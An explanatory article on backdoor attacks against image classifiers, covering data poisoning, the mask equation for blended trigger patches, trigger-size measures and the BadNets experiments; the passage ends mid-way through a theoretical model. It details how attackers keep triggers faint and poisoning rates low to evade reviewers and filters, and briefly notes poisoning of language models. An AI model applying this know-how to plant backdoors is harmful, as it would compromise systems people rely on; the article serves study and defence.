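# Masked trigger patches: how a small blended image region becomes a backdoor in a vision model

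## Background: poisoned training images and hidden triggers

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might label ordinary stop signs correctly but label a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. The attacker chooses the trigger and the wrong label in advance, and usually creates the association between them by tampering with the training images.

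Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the idea in *BadNets* (2017), using small patches and stickers as triggers for classifiers of handwritten digits and street signs. Chen, Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in face-recognition models by adding a few doctored photographs to the training data (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017).

### Images and classifiers

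A computer stores a colour image as an array of numbers. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide has H × W × 3 of them, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. These values usually run from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 rescales them to between 0 and 1. The images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in many backdoor studies, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers.

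An image classifier assigns a label to an array of pixel values. It is usually a neural network that returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. The network's weights, often millions of numbers, determine how it computes those probabilities from the pixels. During training, the trainer supplies images with their correct labels, a loss function measures how far the network's answers are from those labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss. The trainer then measures accuracy on images held back from training.

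A vision model learns to recognise birds from labelled training images rather than from written rules, so it can learn any pattern in those images that predicts the label "bird", even one unrelated to birds. Testing on held-back images covers only the kinds of image in the test set, so a backdoored model can get a perfect score if none of them contains the trigger.

### Planting a backdoor in four steps

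NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Much of the earlier work on poisoning aimed to ruin the model as a whole, and that damage shows up in routine performance figures, whereas a backdoor leaves them almost unchanged.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, describe the standard procedure, which comes down to four steps:

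1. The attacker picks a small number of ordinary images at random.
2. The attacker adds the trigger to each, for example a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner.
3. The attacker changes the label of each to the target class, the label that triggered images should receive later on.
4. The victim trains a model on the mixture of clean and poisoned images.

The backdoor forms even if the victim trains the model correctly. The poisoned images count towards the training loss like any others, and the model can reduce that loss by predicting "bird" whenever the corner pattern is present. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the pattern to a new image and gets the same prediction.

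### Four quantities

Besides the target class, nearly every experiment on backdoors reports a poisoning rate, an attack success rate and a clean accuracy.

The poisoning rate, r, is the share of the training images that the attacker has altered. A reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the whole training set or a single class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a ratio for each. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten classes of 5,000, and the attacker takes 500 images from classes other than birds, adds the trigger and relabels them as birds. The attacker has poisoned 1% of all images, but about 9% of the bird class, which now has 5,500 images.

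The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 such images and the model assigns 970 of them to the target class, the rate is 97%. The rate excludes images that already belong to the target class because a correct answer on them would look like a successful attack. If they were included, a good model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

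Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attacker needs to keep it close to that of an honestly trained model. In Gu and colleagues' setting, a customer pays someone else to train the model and rejects it if its accuracy on the customer's own test images falls below an agreed level.

Recent measurements show that a backdoor can be planted with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained ResNet18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured a clean accuracy of 94.7% without poisoning. With a patch trigger in 5% of all training images, clean accuracy was 94.5% and the attack success rate was 100%. With the patch in only 0.3% of the images, or 150 out of 50,000, clean accuracy was 94.7% and the success rate was still 100%. On Imagenette, a set of larger images in ten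 classes, the same 0.3% gave a success rate of 86.7%, so success rates should be reported with the dataset they were measured on.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the wrong pattern activated the backdoor, a test that later work often omits. This rate should be zero if the attacker wants to be the only one able to use the backdoor.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

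An adversarial example, like an image with a backdoor trigger, is an altered image that a model gets wrong. But a backdoor attacker creates the weakness, while an adversarial example exploits one that training left by accident in a model nobody has tampered with. The attacker typically finds it by computing a small change to the pixels that pushes the image across the boundary into another class. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models".

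To fool a network without a backdoor by putting a sticker on a stop sign, an attacker has to compute a pattern that exploits that network. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can choose any sticker, including one that draws less attention. *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning (where a model learns by trial and error), notes that simple patterns such as blocks of colour have limited effect as adversarial perturbations but are enough for a backdoor.

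According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, so the attacker needs access at two different times. An adversarial example requires only that the attacker can alter the input to a finished model. NIST's description is true of backdoors planted by poisoning, but an attacker who can edit the model itself may not need the training data.

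A planted backdoor can be hard to tell apart from a shortcut that a model learned from clean data. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, studied how to detect backdoors, which it called trojans. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes "natural" trojans that models learn from clean data, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker can potentially exploit these shortcuts much like planted triggers. NIST cites a related theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data without some assumption about the attack. A defender who finds a mark that reliably flips a model's answers has therefore found a vulnerability, but has not yet shown that anyone planted it.

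### What the attacker controls

Published attacks differ widely in how much access the attacker needs. Of the ten that Tajalli and colleagues compared, five require only the ability to poison part of the training data, four also require control of the training process, and one works on a finished model.

In some attacks, the attacker contributes some of the training images and controls nothing else. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set, and pointed out that a single insider on a data-collection team could carry out the attack. Outsiders can also add poisoned images, because many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures, and some of the domains have lapsed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that anyone can buy such domains and so control a modest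 fraction of a dataset.

In some attacks, the attacker controls the whole training process, perhaps as a cloud service that a customer has hired. The attacker can then alter the images, labels, loss function, learning rate and anything else that shapes the weights. The customer can test the finished model but never sees how it was trained.

An attacker can implant a backdoor by directly editing the weights of a trained model, for example before uploading it to a public repository. This may involve no poisoned images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks of this type, including some in which changing a single bit in memory is enough to activate or implant the backdoor.

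The level of access also determines what a defender can inspect. Guo and colleagues point out that an honest trainer can search the training set for poisoned images, whereas a customer who bought the finished model can examine only the model and its inputs.

The opportunity to poison image models seems well established, but there are few records of real attacks on them, and it is unclear how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory. NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training. The real incidents it lists involve a chatbot, email spam filters and a malware-classification service, but no image classifiers. However, Reese and colleagues argue that no single organisation can practically vet all the public data and third-party models it builds on.

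### Dirty labels and clean labels

Step 3 of the standard procedure, changing the label, is also its weak point, because anyone who looks at a picture of a truck labelled "bird" can see that the label is wrong. Attacks that change labels this way are called dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. For example, the attacker might add a corner pattern to pictures of birds that are already labelled "bird".

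Turner and colleagues tested how easily wrong labels give poisoned images away. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. They then inspected the images whose labels fitted worst. About 20 of the first 300 or so were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. This crude filter missed most of the poisoned images, but a few obviously mislabelled pictures with the same odd pattern in the corner may be enough for an investigator to discover the attack.

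The standard attack mostly failed when Turner and colleagues kept the labels correct by poisoning only images from the target class. Even with a quarter of that class poisoned, the success rate passed 50% for only one choice of target class. The model could already recognise these images from their content, so learning the trigger did little to improve its predictions. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes this as a competition between the trigger and the real content of the image. Turner and colleagues got clean-label backdoors to work by making the poisoned images harder to recognise from their content.

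The size of the target class also limits how many images a clean-label attacker can poison. In CIFAR-100, each of the 100 classes holds 1% of the images, so the attacker can poison at most 1% of the whole set. Tajalli and colleagues included Narcissus, a clean-label attack, in their comparison. With 0.3% of all training images poisoned, its success rate on CIFAR-100 was 33.1%, compared with 99.8% for the dirty-label patch. On CIFAR-10 the two were nearly equal, at 98.9% and 100%. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ in their triggers as well as their labels.

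NIST regards the clean-label attacker as the more realistic one, since in many settings someone else assigns the labels. But Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority test only against dirty-label attacks, mostly with simple, visible patches. High detection rates in these papers are therefore mainly evidence of how well defences handle these easier attacks.

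### Why the attacker wants a small, faint mark

Chen and colleagues give a reason to make the trigger hard to notice, which is that people may look at the training data. A reviewer is less likely to throw out an image with a subtle trigger, and other people are less likely to discover the mark and use it themselves. The concern applies to attackers who slip images into someone else's training set, not to those who run the training and so face no reviewer.

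Bystanders may see a physical trigger in use, because someone has to put the sticker on the sign or wear the glasses in front of the camera. Faintness is a disadvantage here because, as Guo and colleagues note, a physical trigger has to keep working as the viewpoint, distance and lighting change. An object that is plainly visible but unremarkable may serve the attacker better. Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and Chen and colleagues used an ordinary pair of reading glasses.

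Automatic checks may find a hidden trigger, either in the training data or in the trained model. NIST observes that filters for training data work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of it, so poisoning more images can make an attack more successful but also easier to detect. Making the trigger small and faint does not hide it from every check. Trigger inversion methods search a trained model for a small mask and pattern that push most images into one class, so they are designed to find small triggers. Tajalli and colleagues also found that attacks which barely change the image often leave conspicuous traces inside the model.

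Faint triggers are also harder for models to learn. Two of the attacks in that comparison, WaNet and BppAttack, use changes that are hard to see instead of a patch. WaNet warps the image slightly, and BppAttack reduces its range of colours. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues set the lower poisoning rate for these two attacks at 2% of all training images (1,000 images), because models have difficulty learning such triggers at 0.3% (150 images). Even with the extra poisoned images, WaNet reached a success rate of 95.3% and BppAttack 69.5%, both below that of the visible patch.

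## The mask equation: combining a clean image with a trigger

A patch in the corner, a pair of glasses and a faint cartoon spread over a whole photograph look like different kinds of trigger, but one equation covers all of them:

x' = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ p

The clean image is x and the triggered image is x', both with pixel values between 0 and 1. The mask, m, is an array the size of the image, with a 1 wherever the trigger acts and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern, p, holds the trigger's pixel values, and the opacity, α, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the pattern shows. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each value in one array by the value at the same position in the other, which differs from matrix multiplication.

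### Following a single pixel

Because ⊙ multiplies position by position, the equation applies to each pixel separately. Outside the mask, m = 0, so αm = 0 and the equation reduces to x' = x. The pixel keeps its original value regardless of the pattern's value there.

Inside the mask, m = 1 and the equation becomes x' = (1 − α)x + αp, which is a weighted average of the old value and the pattern. Suppose an attacker puts a yellow patch with opacity 0.2 over a blue sky. A sky pixel might have the values 0.4 for red, 0.6 for green and 0.9 for blue, while yellow is 1, 1 and 0. The new red value is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, and the same calculation gives 0.68 for green and 0.72 for blue. The pixel becomes a little greyer but is still far from yellow. It would be pure yellow at α = 1 and unchanged at α = 0. A weighted average lies between the two values being averaged, so the result is always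 a valid pixel.

The mask equation is an ordinary image-editing formula, usually called alpha blending. *Portrait Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2022), which is not about backdoors, gives the same formula for laying a partly transparent foreground over a background.

Papers on backdoors arrange the terms of the mask equation in different ways. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) splits the triggered image into three parts: x ⊙ (1 − m) for the pixels outside the mask, (1 − α)(x ⊙ m) for what remains of the original image inside it, and α(m ⊙ p) for the pattern. Adding the first two parts gives x ⊙ (1 − m + m − αm) = x ⊙ (1 − αm), so the three-part version is equivalent to the two-part version, x ⊙ (1 − αm) + α(m ⊙ p).

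### Patches, blends and glasses

Setting α = 1 gives a pasted patch, because the equation becomes x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p and every pixel in the masked region takes the pattern's value. Many papers print only this opaque version. The equation describes only the image, not what the model does with it, so it also applies outside classification. *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a system that searches a database for pictures similar to a query.

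Setting m = 1 everywhere blends the pattern over the whole image like a watermark, giving x' = (1 − α)x + αp. The opacity α must then be well below 1 for the original image to stay visible. *Perturb and Recover* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors, gives α = 0.2 for the standard version of this attack, with random noise as the pattern.

Chen and colleagues wrote down both cases in 2017, along with a third that combines them. They call the pattern a key, k, and define three functions for injecting it into an image:

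- Blended injection computes αk + (1 − α)x over the whole image. Their keys were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise.
- Accessory injection pastes an object such as a pair of glasses. Some of the object's picture is transparent, and R(k) is the set of pixels in that transparent region. A pixel inside R(k) keeps its value from x, and any other pixel takes its value from k.
- Blended accessory injection also leaves the pixels inside R(k) alone, but gives every other pixel the value αk + (1 − α)x.

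Blended accessory injection is the mask equation written in different symbols, where R(k) is the set of pixels with m = 0. It becomes blended injection when R(k) is empty, because the mask is then 1 everywhere, and accessory injection when α = 1.

A whole-image blend changes every pixel, which an attacker standing in front of a camera can hardly do. Restricting the blend to a region allows the trigger to be something anyone can wear, such as a pair of glasses. Chen and colleagues therefore used the same glasses at two opacities, 0.2 in the poisoned training images, where a reviewer might see them, and 1 at test time, when someone wears them. An opacity reported for an attack may thus refer only to the training images.

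### Differences in notation

Some papers use the mask the other way round. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, set the mask to 1 where the image keeps its original pixels and to 0 where the trigger acts. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, do the same. Their formula is

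x' = (1 − m) ⊙ [(1 − α)x + αp] + m ⊙ x

If an equation uses the opposite mask convention, replacing m by 1 − m turns it into the equation at the start of this section. The two conventions are easy to confuse. With a 3 by 3 pixel patch on a 32 by 32 image, reading the mask the wrong way round changes the 1,015 pixels outside the patch and leaves alone the nine that should change.

Both papers also call α the "transparency" of the trigger, although in their formulas a higher α makes the trigger less transparent. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, α is the poisoning rate over the training set. "α = 0.1" could therefore mean a faint trigger in every poisoned image or a fully visible trigger in a tenth of the training images.

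To look for backdoors in a finished model, *Neural Cleanse* (2019) uses a mask whose values can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with no separate opacity. A value of 1 replaces the pixel, a value of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a value of 0.2 has the same effect as m = 1 with α = 0.2. Merging the mask and opacity loses nothing, because only their product αm appears in the equation. The mask is continuous so that a program searching for an unknown mask can adjust each value in small steps, which it couldn't do if the value had to be 0 or 1. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes this continuous mask as the standard formulation for such a search.

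The papers also differ in smaller ways. *Neural Cleanse* applies one mask value to all three colours of a pixel, whereas Truong and colleagues give each colour its own, so a trigger could change only the red values. In *DF-LoGiT* the pattern runs from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 covers 5% of the full range instead of 10%.

### The change depends on the image beneath

Subtracting the clean image from the triggered one shows what the trigger has added. Since (1 − αm) ⊙ x − x = −αm ⊙ x, the difference is

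x' − x = αm ⊙ (p − x)

The attacker chooses α, m and p, but x differs from image to image, so the same trigger changes each one's pixels differently. Even so, *FreeEagle* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors, calls patches and blends "static" triggers because the attacker applies the same operation to every image.

A white patch on a white background is the extreme case. There p = x, so the difference is zero at any opacity. The test attacks in *Neural Cleanse* used a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger, 4 by 4 pixels on traffic-sign photographs of 32 by 32. If that corner of a photograph is already white, adding the square changes nothing. A poisoned training image would then have a wrong label but no trigger, so it could not teach the model to connect the two. A test image would remain clean, so the trigger could not cause the model to assign it to the target class.

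A pattern with both black and white pixels avoids the problem. Over a uniform background of value x, the white pixels differ from the background by 1 − x and the black ones by x, so one of these differences is always at least 0.5. Turner and colleagues used a corner pattern of this type.

The difference formula also limits each pixel's change to at most α, because two pixel values can differ by at most 1. At an opacity of 0.03, which *Perturb and Recover* uses for a blend of coloured stripes, the largest possible change is 0.03, or about 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The actual change is often much smaller, which makes opacities hard to compare between patterns. Truong and colleagues looked for the highest opacity at which a whole-image trigger was not yet completely apparent, and settled on 0.1 for a pattern of grey waves and 0.5 for a pattern derived from the statistics of the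 training images.

### Adding a pattern instead of blending it

Some attacks add a fixed amount to the pixels instead of blending in a trigger. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes both patch and additive triggers. The patch trigger is the opaque version of the mask equation. The additive trigger is x' = clip(x + v), where v is a small perturbation and clip limits each value to the permitted range. The sum needs clipping because it can easily exceed 1, whereas a blend always stays within the range.

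Turner and colleagues used an additive trigger to make their corner pattern less visible. They added a fixed amplitude to each pixel where the pattern was white and subtracted it where the pattern was black. They showed amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. An amplitude of 64 is about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, so it can be compared with a white patch blended at α = 0.25. On a pixel of value 0.4, the additive trigger gives 0.65 and the blend gives 0.55. On a pixel of value 0.9, the additive trigger adds only 0.1, because the result is clipped to 1, and the blend adds 0.025, giving 0.925.

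The two models also differ in how they affect the contrast of the image under the trigger. If two neighbouring pixels differ by 0.4, they still differ by 0.4 after the addition, unless clipping changes their values. Blending with a uniform patch at α = 0.25 reduces the difference to 0.3, because it multiplies every difference under the patch by 1 − α. At the full amplitude of 255, the distinction between the models disappears because adding 255 to any pixel and clipping gives white, while subtracting it gives black, which produces the ordinary opaque pattern.

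### Measuring the size of the change

Researchers compare triggers by reducing the difference d = x' − x to a single number. They mostly use four quantities from a family called the l-norms:

- l0 is the number of values in d that are not zero. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- l1 is the sum of the absolute values in d.
- l2 is the square root of the sum of the squared values.
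- l∞ is the largest absolute value.

The l0 norm measures only the area of the change, while l∞ measures only its strength at the most changed pixel. The l1 and l2 norms reflect both, but l2 gives large changes more weight because it squares them.

Mean squared error, or MSE, is the sum of the squared values divided by the number of values in the image, so it equals l2 squared divided by that number. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, expresses it on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

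PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A higher PSNR means the two images are more alike, and cutting the mean squared error to a tenth adds 10 dB. For identical images, the error is zero and the PSNR is infinite. For images of a fixed size, PSNR contains the same information as l2. Neither accounts for what people notice, which perceptual measures such as SSIM are designed to capture.

For a uniform patch over a uniform background, the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms of the change follow from three numbers: the patch's area in pixels, A; its opacity, α; and the contrast between pattern and background, c = |p − x|. Each pixel under the patch changes by αc, so l0 = A (as long as αc is not zero), l1 = αcA, l2 = αc√A and l∞ = αc.

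### A worked example

For example, an attacker could put a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, over an area where every pixel has the value 0.4. White has the value 1, so the contrast between the patch and the area it covers is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

At α = 1, all nine pixels change by 0.6. The l1 size is 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, and the l2 size is 0.6 × √9 = 1.8. The squared changes add up to 9 × 0.36 = 3.24. The mean squared error is therefore 3.24 / 1,024, or about 0.0032, which gives a PSNR of about 25 dB.

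At α = 0.2, each pixel rises from 0.4 to 0.52, a change of 0.12. The l1, l2 and l∞ sizes all fall to a fifth, while l0 is still 9. The mean squared error falls to a twenty-fifth, and the PSNR rises by about 14 dB.

The attacker could also keep the opacity at 0.2 and enlarge the patch to 15 by 15 pixels, again over values of 0.4.

| White patch | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
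| 3 × 3, α = 1 | 9 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 25 dB |
| 3 × 3, α = 0.2 | 9 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 39 dB |
| 15 × 15, α = 0.2 | 225 | 27 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 25 dB |

The large faint patch has the same l2 size and PSNR as the small opaque one. With the contrast fixed, l2 depends only on α²A, which is 1 × 9 = 9 for the opaque patch and 0.04 × 225 = 9 for the faint one. An attacker who cuts the opacity to a fifth needs 25 times the area to keep l2 the same. If the whole image had the value 0.4, blending white over all of it would give the same l2 at an opacity of about 0.094.

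The two patches would still look quite different. One is a bright dot covering less than 1% of the image, and the other is a pale square covering 22%. The faint patch is five times as large as the opaque one by l1 but only a fifth as large by l∞, so calling one trigger "smaller" than another means little without naming the measure.

*Neural Cleanse* uses another measure, the sum of the mask values. With the opacity merged into the mask, this sum is 9 for the small opaque patch, 1.8 for the small faint one and 45 for the large faint one. The sum ignores colour, so the small opaque patch, if white, still counts as 9 on a white background, where it doesn't change the image.

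These measures also depend on the image's colour format and size. If the same grey image is stored in colour, with three equal values per pixel, the opaque patch changes 27 values instead of nine. Its l1 rises to 16.2 and its l2 to about 3.1, while l∞ and PSNR stay the same. On a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs in this research, the same 3 by 3 patch still has an l2 of 1.8, but its PSNR is about 42 dB because the error is averaged over 49 times as many pixels. PSNR values are therefore not comparable between small and large images.

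An l∞ limit suits a change spread thinly over a whole image better than it suits a patch. Gao and colleagues add such a change to their poisoned images, separately from the trigger, and keep its l∞ norm below 0.032. They set no such limit for the trigger itself, which is an opaque patch. The faint patch in the example, at 0.12, would be almost four times the 0.032 limit.

Theoretical work often calls the size of the change the trigger strength, s, which is easy to confuse with opacity, α. With opacity fixed at α = 0.2, a white 3 by 3 patch produces a change with an l2 size of 0.36 over pixels of value 0.4, 0.06 over pixels of value 0.9, and zero over white pixels.

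### What the equation leaves out

In the mask equation, a pixel's new value depends only on its old value. Warps, such as the one that Nguyen and Tran introduced in *WaNet* (2021), move existing pixels and add no pattern, so the value at one position comes from somewhere nearby. No fixed mask and pattern can reproduce this, because the same warp may leave a plain wall unchanged but change an edge at the same position a good deal.

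A colour filter can obey the rule and still not fit the mask equation. *FreeEagle* mentions a filter that turns a grey image into its negative, x' = 1 − x. The equation can't produce this effect, because blending with a fixed pattern can bring two pixel values closer together but can never reverse their order. Reducing the number of colours doesn't fit either, because it moves pixel values in uneven jumps.

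In other attacks the trigger is specific to each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, generate a separate trigger for every image. In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), the colour of the pattern depends on the part of the image that it covers. Pang and colleagues and Truong and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the pattern be a function of the image, p(x). But with α = 1, m = 1 everywhere and no restriction on p(x), the pattern can be the finished triggered image, so the equation describes every possible alteration, including warps and negatives. The equation is therefore informative about a trigger only if the pattern is fixed or varies in some limited way. A patch that moves is a milder case. Truong and colleagues tested a square at a random position, which needs a new mask for each image but always has the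 same shape and colour.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extend the equation in a more structured way. They convert the image into some other representation, mix in the trigger there with a mask and a pattern, and convert the result back to pixels:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

Here φ is the conversion, φ⁻¹ reverses it, and t is the pattern in the new representation. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the mask equation again, with any opacity merged into m. With other choices of φ, Wang and colleagues also cover filters, warps and reduced colours. This makes detection harder, because a search over all conversions can find changes that alter a model's answers but are unrelated to the backdoor. Wang and colleagues had to add conditions to rule these out. *DeBackdoor* (2025), another detection method, takes a less ambitious approach. It uses the mask equation for patches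 and blends, and separate functions for warps and for noise generated by a neural network.

Physical triggers fit the equation only roughly. A white sticker in the shade may appear mid-grey in the photograph, and it may cast a shadow on pixels outside the mask. When the camera moves, the sticker's shape and position in the image change. Each photograph would therefore need its own mask and pattern, and the attacker controls neither exactly. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, different people could activate the backdoor by wearing the same glasses at different angles to the camera, so a model can tolerate at least some of this variation.

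*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes backdoor triggers that occur in unaltered images, such as a car in a rare colour. The attacker does not modify the image when using the backdoor, so there is no clean version to subtract from it, and the l-norms and PSNR do not apply.

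## How training turns a patch into a signal the model obeys

The mask equation describes how an attacker changes an image. To see why a model trained on such images comes to react to the change, it helps to start with the training loss. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) divides the training set into a clean part and a poisoned part, and the loss splits in the same way:

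L = (1 − r) × L_clean + r × L_poisoned

L_clean and L_poisoned are the average losses on the two parts, and r is the poisoning rate over the whole training set.

The second term can make up most of the loss even when r is small. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. Suppose the attacker has poisoned 1% of all images, and the model already classifies ordinary objects well but does not yet respond to the patch. It gives the correct label of a clean image a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01. For a truck with the patch and the label "bird", it gives "bird" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. After weighting, the clean images contribute 0.010 to the total and the poisoned ones 0.069. The poisoned images therefore account for 87% of the remaining loss, and reducing it further mostly means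 fitting them.

### Why a repeated patch is easy to learn

The model could fit the poisoned images by memorising each one, but learning the patch is easier. Photographs of birds vary in pose, colour and background, whereas the patch always has the same pixels, position and label. A change to the weights that raises the "bird" score of one patched truck therefore raises the score of every other patched image.

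*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, supports this account. It compared the weight updates from poisoned and clean images and found that those from poisoned images were larger and more similar to one another, especially early in training. It attributes this to poisoned images all pushing the model towards one class, while clean images push it towards many.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that under all nine attacks it tested, the training loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few epochs (passes through the training set). Raising the poisoning rate made it fall faster still. But *BackdoorBench* found cases in which the backdoor formed even though the loss on images with a BadNets patch fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, so fast learning is evidently not necessary.

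*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that uses the patch's simplicity by adding a shallow side branch to the network during training. The branch has too little capacity to learn complex objects quickly, but it fits the trigger early, which leaves the main network little error from which to learn the backdoor. The difference in learning speed is temporary and appears mainly at the start of training.

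Clean accuracy can remain unchanged because the model can satisfy both parts of the loss at once. If part of the network responds only to the patch, its output is close to zero on clean images, so connecting it to the "bird" score barely changes the predictions for those images. The patch also gives the model a way to account for the wrong labels. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) relabelled 10% of a small CIFAR-10 training set. Clean accuracy was 86.2% without a visible patch and 89.1% with a fully opaque patch on the same share of images. This is only modest evidence, because the difference is small and did not appear on handwritten digits.

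### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues first imagined a backdoor made of two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classifier whenever the trigger is detected. But the customer chooses the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network. The experiments therefore tested whether an ordinary network could do both tasks through its weights alone.

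The first tests used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network that reached 99.5% accuracy without poisoning. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original images. In the mask equation, x is 0 and p is 1 there, so the trigger changes each pixel it covers as much as possible, and no clean image contains it.

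The single-pixel experiment covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The least successful attack, which turned a 1 into a 5, still worked on 99.91% of triggered digits. The error on clean digits ranged from 0.45% to 0.67% across the 90 networks, compared with 0.5% for the network without a backdoor.

In a harder variant, the network had to label a triggered 0 as 1, a triggered 1 as 2, and so on. To do this, it must recognise both the digit and the trigger and combine them, so a simple link from patch to label cannot explain the result. The average error was still only 0.56% on triggered digits and 0.48% on clean ones.

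In these experiments, the attacker had full control of training. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the learning rate or batch size before training converged, which an attacker who only contributes images could not do. They also poisoned a large share of the training set by later standards. They compared 10%, 33% and 50%, and the attack already worked at 10%.

The second set of tests used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a network that locates and classifies signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues scaled each sticker to the size of the sign in the photograph, but could not adjust it for the sign's angle.

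| Trigger | Stop signs classified as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Accuracy fell in the target class, although the averages look harmless. On genuine speed-limit signs, it dropped by 12 percentage points with the bomb and by about 4 to 5 points with the other two stickers. A customer who checked each class separately would have had reason to investigate.

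Gu and colleagues tested the backdoor outside the dataset by sticking a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographing it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used one photograph of one sign, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how reliably.

### What changed inside the networks

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a high output wherever the pixels match its weights. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that appeared to respond only to the trigger.

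They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because the stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so no single small grid of weights matches them all. But in the last convolutional layer, which combines the outputs of earlier layers, three groups of neurons were active when the sticker was present and inactive when it was not.

A further experiment suggests that these neurons help cause the backdoor behavior rather than merely being active when it occurs. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored US network and retrained the final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. Multiplying the input weights of these neurons by 20 lowered accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so the neurons must have had some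 role in classifying ordinary signs.

### A theory of strength and poisoning rate

An attacker can compensate for poisoning fewer images by making the trigger stronger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, quantified this trade-off for a model simple enough to solve exactly. They were partly motivated by *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that poisoning a language model takes roughly the same number of documents however large the training set is.

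Their theory replaces images with points in a space of many dimensions. The points form three clusters, each with random noise around its centre:

- Clean images of the source class lie around a centre μ and have the label +1.
- Clean images of the target class lie around −μ and have the label −1.
- Poisoned images lie around μ + s·v and have the label −1.

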